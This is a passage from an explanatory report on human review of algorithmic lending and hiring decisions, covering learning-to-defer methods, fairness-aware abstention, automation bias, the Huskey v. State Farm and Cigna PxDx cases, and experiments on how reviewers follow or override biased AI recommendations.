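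L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ)·ℓ(yᵢ, mᵢ) + sᵢ·(ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ) + γ)].

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a decision was, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the reviewer. Each case adds to the total either the model's loss or the reviewer's loss plus the penalty. Older methods replace the reviewer's loss, ℓ(yᵢ, dᵢ), with a constant, which assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case.

For example, suppose the loss is the chance of error, and referring a case to a person adds 3 percentage points to it. A model might misjudge 30% of self-employed applicants, and the underwriters 40%. A confidence rule would refer these cases, but learning to defer keeps them with the model. For applicants who have sent in bank statements, the model might err 15% of the time and the underwriters 5%. Learning to defer sends these cases to a person, even though the model is more confident about them than about the self-employed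 applicants.

Madras and colleagues also added a fairness penalty to L for gaps between groups in the final false positive and false negative rates. They tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second model simulating the reviewer. In one test with the court data, they reversed the simulated reviewer's decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time. The system learned to refer fewer younger defendants and more older ones, and at its best it was more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. When the simulated reviewer was strongly biased, the system referred the two racial groups at different rates to offset the bias.

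A lender would find this hard to copy because it would need the true outcomes of its underwriters' decisions, and there are none for the applicants they refused. The formula also treats dᵢ as fixed, as if underwriters would judge a file the same way regardless of which other files they review.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, using training images of which about 3% showed the condition to be detected. When the methods referred about a tenth of all cases, they referred 38% to 48% of those showing the condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that a long run of the same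 answer made people doubt correct judgements, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis.

The rare class here is an outcome, not a demographic group. In lending, that outcome would usually be default, so a deferral method could fill the underwriters' queue with applicants who will not repay. If underwriters reacted as the participants did, they would start approving some of these applicants. Galaxy images are very different from loan files, but the experiment gives a lender reason to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it actually sends them.

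### Newer methods and what they send to the reviewer

Later versions of learning to defer let the developer set limits directly. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best rule for dividing cases under several constraints at once, such as limits on the expert's workload and on unfairness. But fairness is still not a standard part of these systems. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) presents a method with no explicit fairness constraint and cautions that the pattern of referrals in a loan system could leak demographic information. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that fairness benchmarks leave out deferral.

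Another approach refers a case to a person because the prediction looks unfair, even if the model's confidence is high. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called IFAC. It first searches a model's past predictions for patterns in which one group gets a bad result and otherwise similar people mostly get a good one. If a new case fits such a pattern, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. It treats the prediction as suspect if the share with good outcomes is more than 30 percentage points higher in the reference group.

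A person reviews a prediction if it is suspect or the model was uncertain about it, but not both. If both are true, the program reverses the prediction without human review.

Lenders and colleagues tested this on US data with a program that predicted whether someone had a high income and withheld about 20% of its answers. The error that matters most here is predicting a low income for a high earner. When the program withheld only uncertain answers, the rate of this error differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women, a wider gap than when it withheld none. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 20 points. Overall accuracy was 78% with no answers withheld, 83% with only uncertain answers withheld, and 80% with IFAC.

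These figures cover only the cases the program kept. Nobody reviewed the others, so the gap for the whole population could be larger or smaller, depending on how reviewers would decide them. But IFAC lets the reviewer compare an applicant with similar people, which a single file does not. The paper describes two Black women in management whose predicted incomes were low, although most similar white men earned a lot. In one case, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer could reasonably let the prediction stand. In the other, the men matched her on both, so a reviewer would have grounds to change it. A lender would need race and sex data to run these comparisons, and using that data to route live applications would raise the disparate-treatment problem again.

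### When the review is the burden

A referral can also harm the applicant, who has to wait for an answer and may have to supply more documents. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical UK lender whose system withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to loan officers. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are underrepresented in the training data. Applicants from these groups would therefore wait longer, and their result would depend more on which officer handled the case. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination, the UK counterpart of disparate impact, unless the lender can justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Their argument is based on legal analysis and does not use referral data from a lender.

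Some prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, which avoids a separate queue. However, an officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved, and they acknowledge that this could leave protected groups worse off. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) instead proposes having the model abstain on a subgroup only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both a uniform yes and a uniform no. A lack of data alone would then not send a small subgroup to manual review.

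A firm could also use review to deter customers it does not want. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention". Approval rates would not fully reveal it, because applicants who give up during a long review may never be counted as refusals.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a pending insurance case, the plaintiffs allege that State Farm's algorithms disproportionately flag Black policyholders' claims for this kind of extra scrutiny. They do not have to prove that anyone intended this. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer in December 2022, and a second homeowner later joined. The original *Class Action Complaint* cites a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners with State Farm policies. State Farm responded that it treats all customers fairly and promptly pays what it owes, Courthouse News reported.

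The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* describes the proposed class as Black policyholders in certain states who had to send extra paperwork, dealt with claims handlers three or more times, or waited over a month for a resolution. A policyholder can belong to the class without having had a claim refused. An insurer could pay every claim in full, so that the ratio of payment rates between groups was 1.0, and still make one group send far more paperwork and wait far longer. To detect this, the insurer would have to compare referral rates, document requests and waiting times between groups.

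In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some claims but let the disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed. In February 2024, a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, to the tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. He noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025, the court denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery. Discovery was still under way on 19 February 2026, and the Clearinghouse lists the class question as pending and shows no prevailing party.

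## Why reviewers defer to the model's output

An underwriter can have every document needed to spot a wrongful refusal and still sign it, because the model has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it since automatic systems entered cockpits and control rooms. They distinguish it from automation complacency, which is a lapse in monitoring a system that has been working well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented the problem.

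### How deference develops

Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once. An underwriter with forty files waiting and a phone that keeps ringing has limited attention, and it makes sense to give less of it to a model that has been right all week. Parasuraman and Manzey describe how complacency reinforces itself. A careless check usually does no harm because the output was correct anyway, so people learn to check less. If they notice a failure, they become more careful again.

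In lending, reviewers have little chance to learn that a model's refusals are wrong. Wrongful approvals eventually lead to missed payments, but applicants who are refused never get the chance to show that they would have repaid the loan. An underwriter could therefore agree with bad refusals for years without seeing evidence of the mistakes.

The output can also influence a reviewer who reads the whole file. Most systems show the score or recommendation first, so it becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Two late payments look like confirmation of a problem next to a score of 592, but like a bad month next to a score of 720. More time with the file may not remove this effect, because the reviewer already has an answer in mind.

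Reviewers have good reason to agree with the model when its errors are rare. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 refusals were wrongful, so the odds that any given refusal was wrongful were 1 to 49. Suppose an underwriter notices something odd that is five times as likely in a wrongful refusal as in a sound one. The odds rise to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%, so an underwriter who signs off on the refusal anyway will be right about ten times out of eleven. Agreeing in each such case is reasonable if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but it leaves many of the wrongful refusals in place.

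Short deadlines make reviewers more likely to defer, since the model's answer is available at once and an independent one takes work. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) that people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

Reviewers may also agree to protect themselves. An underwriter who overrides a refusal has put their name on the loan, and if the borrower defaults, a manager can ask why they ignored the model. An underwriter who agrees with a wrongful refusal will rarely hear about it again. Let p be the underwriter's estimate of the chance that the refusal is wrongful, C the blame they expect for a mistaken override, and B the blame they expect for leaving a wrongful refusal in place. If they care only about blame, they will override when

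p·B > (1 − p)·C,  which is the same as  p > C / (B + C).

Reviewers who would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding a refusal and wrongly approving one will override whenever they think the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings nine times as much blame, they have to be more than 90% sure, so a reviewer who is 80% sure that the model is wrong will still approve the refusal. The reviewer has paid attention and found the error, so strictly speaking this is not automation bias. The applicant gets the same refusal, but a more noticeable warning on the screen would not change the decision.

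### Omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not alert them to a problem. For example, a lender's software normally flags payslips that look altered but misses one, and the underwriter approves the loan despite mismatched fonts that they would have noticed without the software. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the model recommends refusal because of an unpaid mortgage, and the underwriter refuses even though the mortgage began when the applicant was eleven.

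A commission error can happen because the underwriter never opens the credit report, looks at the date without taking it in, or notices the contradiction but assumes that the model used information they do not have. A log of which pages the underwriter opened would identify the first failure but could not distinguish between the other two.

Deference can let discrimination through in two ways. When a system that checks for fairness raises no alarm, a reviewer may assume there is nothing to find. A biased recommendation leads to discrimination more directly, since the reviewer only has to accept it. The best-known recent experiment on bias in AI-assisted hiring tested how people respond to such recommendations.

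### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. In each of four scenarios, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men with suitable experience, and two were equally suitable men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

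The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT-4o, had 40 other people rate them, and kept those with the most similar ratings. They then indicated race by adding names and memberships, such as in an Asian student association. Because each side had two qualified candidates, anyone who picked three qualified people had to pick two from one side and one from the other. The main measure was how often participants chose a majority of white candidates.

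Participants did the first scenario without AI. The other three came in random order: one with a neutral AI that recommended one white and one non-white candidate, one with a moderately biased AI and one with a severely biased AI. The rates of moderate bias came from a simulation in which three real language models ranked résumés. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Some participants saw AI that favoured non-white candidates, the reverse of the usual pattern. Eight of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as sales engineer, and eight were poorly paid, such as usher.

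The table gives the share of scenarios in which the AI favoured white candidates and the estimated share in which participants did.

| Recommendation | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
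| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference by race. With moderately biased AI, their choices stayed within about six percentage points of its recommendations. They resisted severely biased AI a little, but their choices still moved between 67% and 81% of the way from those they made without AI to its recommendations.

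These choices give an adverse impact ratio, which is the selection rate for non-white candidates divided by the rate for white candidates. If p is the share of scenarios with a white majority, the white rate is (1 + p)/2 and the non-white rate is (2 − p)/2. For high-paid jobs, the ratio was about 1.01 without AI. It fell to 0.71 when the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates and to 0.58 when it was severely biased. The ratio could not fall below 0.50, because participants had to pick a third person after the two white candidates. Human review therefore raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.58 under severe bias and did not raise it under moderate bias.

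Participants could hardly have recognized moderate bias, since each saw it in only one scenario. A recommendation of two white candidates looks the same whether the AI favours white candidates three-quarters of the time or half the time. An underwriter reviewing a single loan file faces the same limit. Severe bias was easier to suspect, and participants departed from the AI's recommendations somewhat more when the bias was severe.

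Afterwards, 52.5% of participants rated the recommendations as good quality, and 48.9% said they had been moderately important to their decisions. The AI influenced even those who called its recommendations poor. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for a high-paid job when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI.

People who said the recommendations had not been important were harder to sway when severe bias followed the stereotype, with white candidates recommended for high-paid jobs and non-white candidates for low-paid ones. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 when the bias ran the other way. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice stereotypical bias more easily than bias in an unfamiliar direction. HR Dive reported the lead author's summary that people went along with the AI unless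 its bias was obvious. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, so they are tentative. In the same analysis, neither experience of hiring nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict people's choices.

The percentages may not apply directly to a bank, because participants were recruited from an online panel and would never meet the candidates or answer for a bad choice. The qualified résumés were also about equally good, so following the AI sacrificed little or no quality. Participants might have resisted more if the AI had passed over a clearly better candidate. But lenders often send borderline applications to human reviewers, who may follow a recommendation just as easily in those cases.

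The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers dropped 345 of 2,300 scenarios because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. That removed careless answers, but it may also have removed some people who were ignoring the AI. The researchers excluded more scenarios because of an error in the proportions of recommendations, leaving 1,526. The estimates are so imprecise that a 12-point difference between no AI and neutral AI for low-paid jobs was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that biased recommendations have a large influence, but it cannot rule out that people correct moderate bias by a few points.

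The participants also had only this task, whereas the older research links complacency to juggling several tasks. Their behaviour may have come more from anchoring, or from using the AI to break a tie, than from inattention. The experiment did not separate these causes.

### Evidence that people do not always follow

Earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias. Wilson and colleagues list *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) among the studies with inconsistent findings. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people judged German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI once they noticed its bias. Allegheny County's call workers often resisted scores that were too low.

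*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a contrary result among professional recruiters. The study covered 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, Jobindex's software gave the recruiter a list of recommended candidates. The recruiter could examine the list and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for others, or go straight to the search. The researchers measured whether suitably qualified men and women had equal chances of selection.

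Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations before searching for themselves produced the fairest lists. More deliberation was also associated with fairer results. That the combination was fairer than the AI alone suggests the recruiters did not simply copy its bias.

The work at Jobindex was very different from approving a recommendation, though. Recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted about 23 people, so they had to build most of each list themselves. The database also hid names, photographs and gender. An underwriter reviewing one refused application has no other candidates to search for and may see the applicant's name.

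Recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it looked, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs for which they used the AI. Kaya works for Jobindex, so a replication elsewhere would be useful. Still, the result suggests that people may defer less when they have to produce something of their own than when they only have to confirm an answer.

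Better AI can make it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel." The result fits the older theory that people pay less attention to a reliable system. A lender that improves its model therefore cannot assume its reviewers will remain as effective.

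None of these experiments involved loan applications. The European Commission has run an experiment on lending and hiring, and reviewers' own preferences also affected the decisions they made with an AI's advice.

### Deference in regulated firms

A person can be formally responsible for a decision and spend almost no time on it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx that let its doctors deny claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month.

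At about 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals would take doctors about 100 hours, and the director's 60,000 would take 20. A former Cigna doctor called the procedure "click and submit" and said that 50 refusals took ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. No one can read a medical record that fast, so on these figures the doctor's approval could not have caught an error that was visible only in the record.

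The reporting described a process that let Cigna's doctors refuse to pay for care without looking at the file. It does not show automation bias in the psychological sense, because the doctors did not read a file and then trust the computer over it. It also does not show that Cigna treated any protected group worse. But an insurer or a lender could call such an arrangement human review, and its records would show a qualified person's approval on every case.

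Cigna disputed this account. After two members brought a class action in California over the system, the company said it used technology to verify the coding of claims for common, low-cost procedures so that it could pay doctors faster, The Hospitalist reported. Cigna also said the check took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. The distinction between refusing treatment and refusing payment is reasonable, although a patient whose claim fails may still receive the bill. If the check only compares codes, 1.2 seconds might be enough, but then the doctor adds little to what the software has done.

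ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee that requested documents from Cigna in May 2023 pointed to appeals in the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled people. Members appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for procedures, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Appealed refusals are not typical of the rest, and these figures do not measure PxDx. But they show that a firm can internally approve many decisions that would be overturned on closer review.

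In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Misaligned incentives followed with 27%, gaps in skills with 21% and unauthorized use of AI with 17%. The survey measured bankers' concerns, not how often their reviewers miss errors.

Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business told the same publication that people are bad at finding one-in-a-million errors and that someone who checks a system every day and finds nothing wrong will "tune out". Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said AI output had become so good that he could see how people might stop verifying it properly. This particularly concerned him in risk and credit, where he thinks people still know more about what is going on.

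Thorough checking is expensive. Hall gave the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them, which may cost more than doing the work by hand. He expects firms to be tempted to leave those hours out of their accounts, and eventually to remove the reviewers. A bank that keeps its reviewers but allows them only three minutes per review has also removed much of the checking.

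Executives can also defer to a model outside any formal review process. Trevor Barran, who runs a company that matches businesses with lenders, told American Banker that he sometimes hears executives justify a decision by saying that a language model recommended it (*Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*). *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, October 2026) reported similar warnings from bank leaders and academics about AI that reinforces bad decisions. These are anecdotes and warnings, but they concern systems that produce fluent arguments as well as scores, and a persuasive argument may be harder to reject than a number.

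### Signs of a rubber stamp

A careful reviewer will agree with a model almost every time if the model makes few errors that anyone could see in a file, so frequent agreement does not prove that a reviewer has stopped thinking. A lender can look at the override rate, the time spent on each file, and how often the reviewer accepts deliberately wrong outputs in test cases. The hypothetical reviewers below show why the lender needs all three measures.

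| Reviewer | Override rate | Median time per file | Wrong test cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 0.5% | 6 minutes | 15% |
| Rubber stamp | 0.5% | 15 seconds | 95% |
| Overrides for irrelevant reasons | 5% | 6 minutes | 90% |

The careful reviewer and the one who rubber-stamps the model's decisions have the same override rate. The reviewer with the highest rate looks the most independent but misses nearly all the model's errors, perhaps because they make exceptions for applicants they like. A target for overrides would encourage such exceptions.

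Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. Deloitte gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's credit team overrides its AI less and less over eighteen months while the model's measured accuracy stays the same. No alarm goes off, but a later review finds that the analysts had gradually stopped using their own judgement on unusual cases. The steady accuracy is a clue, because analysts had no obvious reason to agree more often with a model that had not improved. A change in the mix of applicants could also explain the fall, so the lender would have to compare similar files from before and after.

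Time per file is most useful for identifying decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have used the documents. If opening the credit report and bank statements takes a minute, a decision after 15 seconds cannot have used them. A long time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did use them, because someone can leave a file open during lunch. An average can also mislead, since nine files at 10 seconds and one at 30 minutes average more than three minutes. The lender should therefore look at the whole distribution and check whether the reviewer opened the documents that mattered.

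Firms can use test cases to measure directly how well reviewers detect errors. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose paper American Banker discusses, recommends that firms periodically insert errors into AI output and record whether reviewers find them. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. A lender could test an underwriter with a refusal based on another person's debt, leaving evidence of the mix-up elsewhere in the file. It would also need to include cases the AI got right, to count false alarms.

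If an underwriter catches 85% of 40 planted errors, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish this underwriter from one who always accepts the model's output, but not from a colleague who catches 80%. For someone who reviews 50 refusals a month, 40 test cases a year would add about 7% to the workload. If 2% of refusals are naturally wrong, the test cases would also raise the number of errors the underwriter sees from one a month to about four. Seeing errors more often may keep underwriters more alert, so the result could overstate how well they do when there are no tests.

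Planted errors of this kind test whether a reviewer can find a mistake in one file. To test for deference to a discriminatory model, a lender would have to adapt the Washington design by giving its underwriters comparable test files from both groups. Some files would have no recommendation, some would have even-handed recommendations, and some would have recommendations that favour one group. If the gap in approvals between the groups widens only when the recommendations are biased, the underwriters are passing on the model's bias, even if each decision looks defensible.

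## How reviewers' own preferences shape their overrides

An underwriter who stays alert and often disagrees with the model can still make lending decisions less fair. An underwriter who trusts applicants of one nationality more than another may look harder for reasons to overturn the model's refusals of the first group, and may see every such approval as good judgement.

Psychologists describe two ways of resisting a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion means discounting the advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People may do this to stay in control or because they do not understand how the machine reached its answer. Selective adherence means following the advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined selective adherence among public officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). *The Impact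 of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites their paper for the point that people give more weight to outputs that confirm their biases and contest those that do not. It also cites a study of police officers, who followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition.

### How a fair model can lead to unfair decisions

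Suppose the invented lender replaces its model with one that approves half the applicants in each group, so the adverse impact ratio is 1.0. Reviewers then check every decision. They reverse 4% of the model's approvals and 10% of its refusals in group A, and 10% of its approvals and 4% of its refusals in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's approvals | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Approvals that reviewers reverse | 160 | 100 |
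| Refusals that reviewers reverse | 400 | 40 |
| Final approvals | 4,240 (53%) | 940 (47%) |

The ratio falls to 0.89. Yet reviewers overrode the model in 7% of cases in both groups, so a lender that compared only override rates would miss the disparity. To detect it, the lender would have to count reversed approvals and reversed refusals separately.

A fair model might help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more effectively. The argument comes from the economist T. A. Khan, and Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate it with a woman and a man applying for the same job. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6, but the manager will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better. An accurate AI shows that she is only one point better, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the manager has to guess and might rate her 8 and him 5, in which case she would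 be hired.

The effect depends on how far ahead the woman is. Let d be her true lead, t the lead the manager demands, and σ the typical size of the manager's error in guessing d. If these errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the manager hires her is

P = Φ((d − t)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With t = 2 and σ = 2, a woman with a one-point lead has a 31% chance without the AI and none with it. A woman with a three-point lead has a 69% chance without the AI and is certain of the job with it. Accurate information therefore hurts the women whose lead is narrow and helps those whose lead is wide, and its overall effect depends on how many there are of each.

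### The European Commission's experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues tested how professionals combine an AI's advice with their own preferences. They first recruited applicants so that participants would choose between real people with money at stake.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and managed 61 on average. The second stood in for a loan. Each applicant would receive 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment would turn into 300. Applicants decided how many points to give back to the lender and were free to return none. On average, they chose to return 108.

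The researchers then trained four models, two for hiring and two for lending, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which participants saw as an "interview" score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and both models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had first tried reweighing, the method Alcarva tested on loan data, but could not get it to protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both inputs. This lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

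Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. A third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses, and a separate grade for each characteristic.

Participants earned money according to the performance of one of the people they had chosen. A banker received the amount that person had decided to repay. A recruiter received four points for each correct sum, minus a wage of 100 points.

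Before choosing, participants stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers showed them a table of these preferences and, if they had an AI, a table of the AI's preferences in the same format. The researchers also told participants with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and checked that they understood this.

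### What the professionals did with the advice

Participants hardly followed either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Ignoring the AI's advice made participants' choices worse. The table compares the applicants they chose with those they would have chosen by always following the AI.

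| | Lending: average points repaid | Hiring: average correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI, participants' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, following every recommendation | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI, participants' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, following every recommendation | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Participants without an AI did no better than chance, and having one did not improve their results. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion. The models' advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no separate test set and the models graded people from the group they had been trained on.

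The effect of the grades was small but enough to change who benefited. Without an AI, participants slightly favoured women. The estimates imply that they would choose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's 2024 conference paper. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

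The full 2025 report makes a more cautious claim about gender. It reports that both AIs reduced the overall preference for women, and that the reversal occurred among male participants, whom the generic AI moved from favouring women to favouring men. The effect on female participants was weaker. Together, the two accounts support the claim that human oversight failed to cancel the AI's bias, but leave unclear whether the average participant ended up discriminating against women.

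German participants still favoured German applicants when they had the fair AI, a model from which nationality had been removed. Participants of both nationalities had said beforehand that they preferred applicants from their own country, and those with no AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country.

### Did participants adhere selectively?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of people they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The higher agreement does not necessarily show selective adherence, in which people give more weight to advice they welcome. Suppose a reviewer working alone picks the man in 60% of mixed pairs, and a recommendation adds five percentage points to the chances of whoever receives it. That reviewer will agree with 65%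 of the recommendations for men and 45% of those for women, even though the advice has the same influence in both cases.

Separating the AI's influence from people's existing preferences requires comparing choices made with and without advice. In the experiment, participants who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Most of the apparent selectivity in following advice may therefore reflect preferences that people would have acted on anyway. The larger shift among men, who were more likely than women to prefer male applicants, is better evidence that a biased AI has more influence on people who already share its bias.

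The stable relationship is also weak evidence against Khan's argument that accurate advice helps prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, since people who largely ignore the grades can't use them that way. An underwriter who took an accurate score seriously and then added a personal adjustment would be closer to the manager in Khan's example.

Participants had little insight into the AI's fairness or their own reliance on it. Those who used the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account. People who reported relying on the AI did not follow it more than others did. A lender therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how independent or fair they are.

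### Loyalty to the employer

The team later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. Many saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its policies, including those that favoured some applicants. When asked about an AI's recommendations, one banker in Germany wanted to know whose perspective to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said whether to favour applicants with certain characteristics depended on company policy.

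A reviewer with no personal preference between Germans and Italians could still accept a biased refusal because it seems to serve the bank. Gaudeul and colleagues connect this to research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm and attributed this to obedience to authority, which lets responsibility pass to whoever gives the instructions.

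Interviewees also said they would override an AI because they thought they were better at judging someone's particular situation and at seeing how characteristics fit together. One banker said that staff could depart from a risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their own view of the person's credibility. The banker may learn something in that conversation that the model lacks, such as a new contract that will double the customer's income, but may also find the customer credible only because they speak and dress like the banker.

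One interviewee reasoned aloud that a German applicant probably had better pay and working conditions than an Italian one. A reviewer can draw on nationality in this way even when it is not among the model's inputs. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their past decisions had turned out well.

### How far the experiment applies to lending

The stakes were tiny. A banker who always followed the AI would have gained 33 to 43 cents on average, and a recruiter 22 to 84 cents. No participant could lose a job or have to explain a default to a manager. When a mistake costs thousands of euros, people might take good advice more seriously, or they might become more attached to their own judgement.

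The profiles were also much simpler than a loan file. Each contained six facts, and reviewers had no documents to check and could not ask questions. Professional knowledge of debts and missed payments probably helped little, because the "loan" measured how generous a stranger would be with money they were free to keep.

The researchers made the "fair" models by removing gender and nationality as inputs, but the remaining inputs could still act as proxies, and the models still used age, which is also a protected characteristic. The experiment can show how people respond to a model that doesn't use gender or nationality, but not how they would respond to one that gives each group equal approval rates or equal error rates.

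Another kind of fair input is a list of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people assessed such lists. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias for some professions, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

### Risk scores and race

Experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran with online workers suggest that advice can also widen racial gaps. In one, participants estimated the risk that criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score, and all were paid for accurate predictions. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, much like the Commission's professionals. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

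The scores also raised people's risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. One would expect this if people more readily accept a high score for someone they already consider dangerous. A model's error rates would not reveal this disparity, because it arises from how people use the score.

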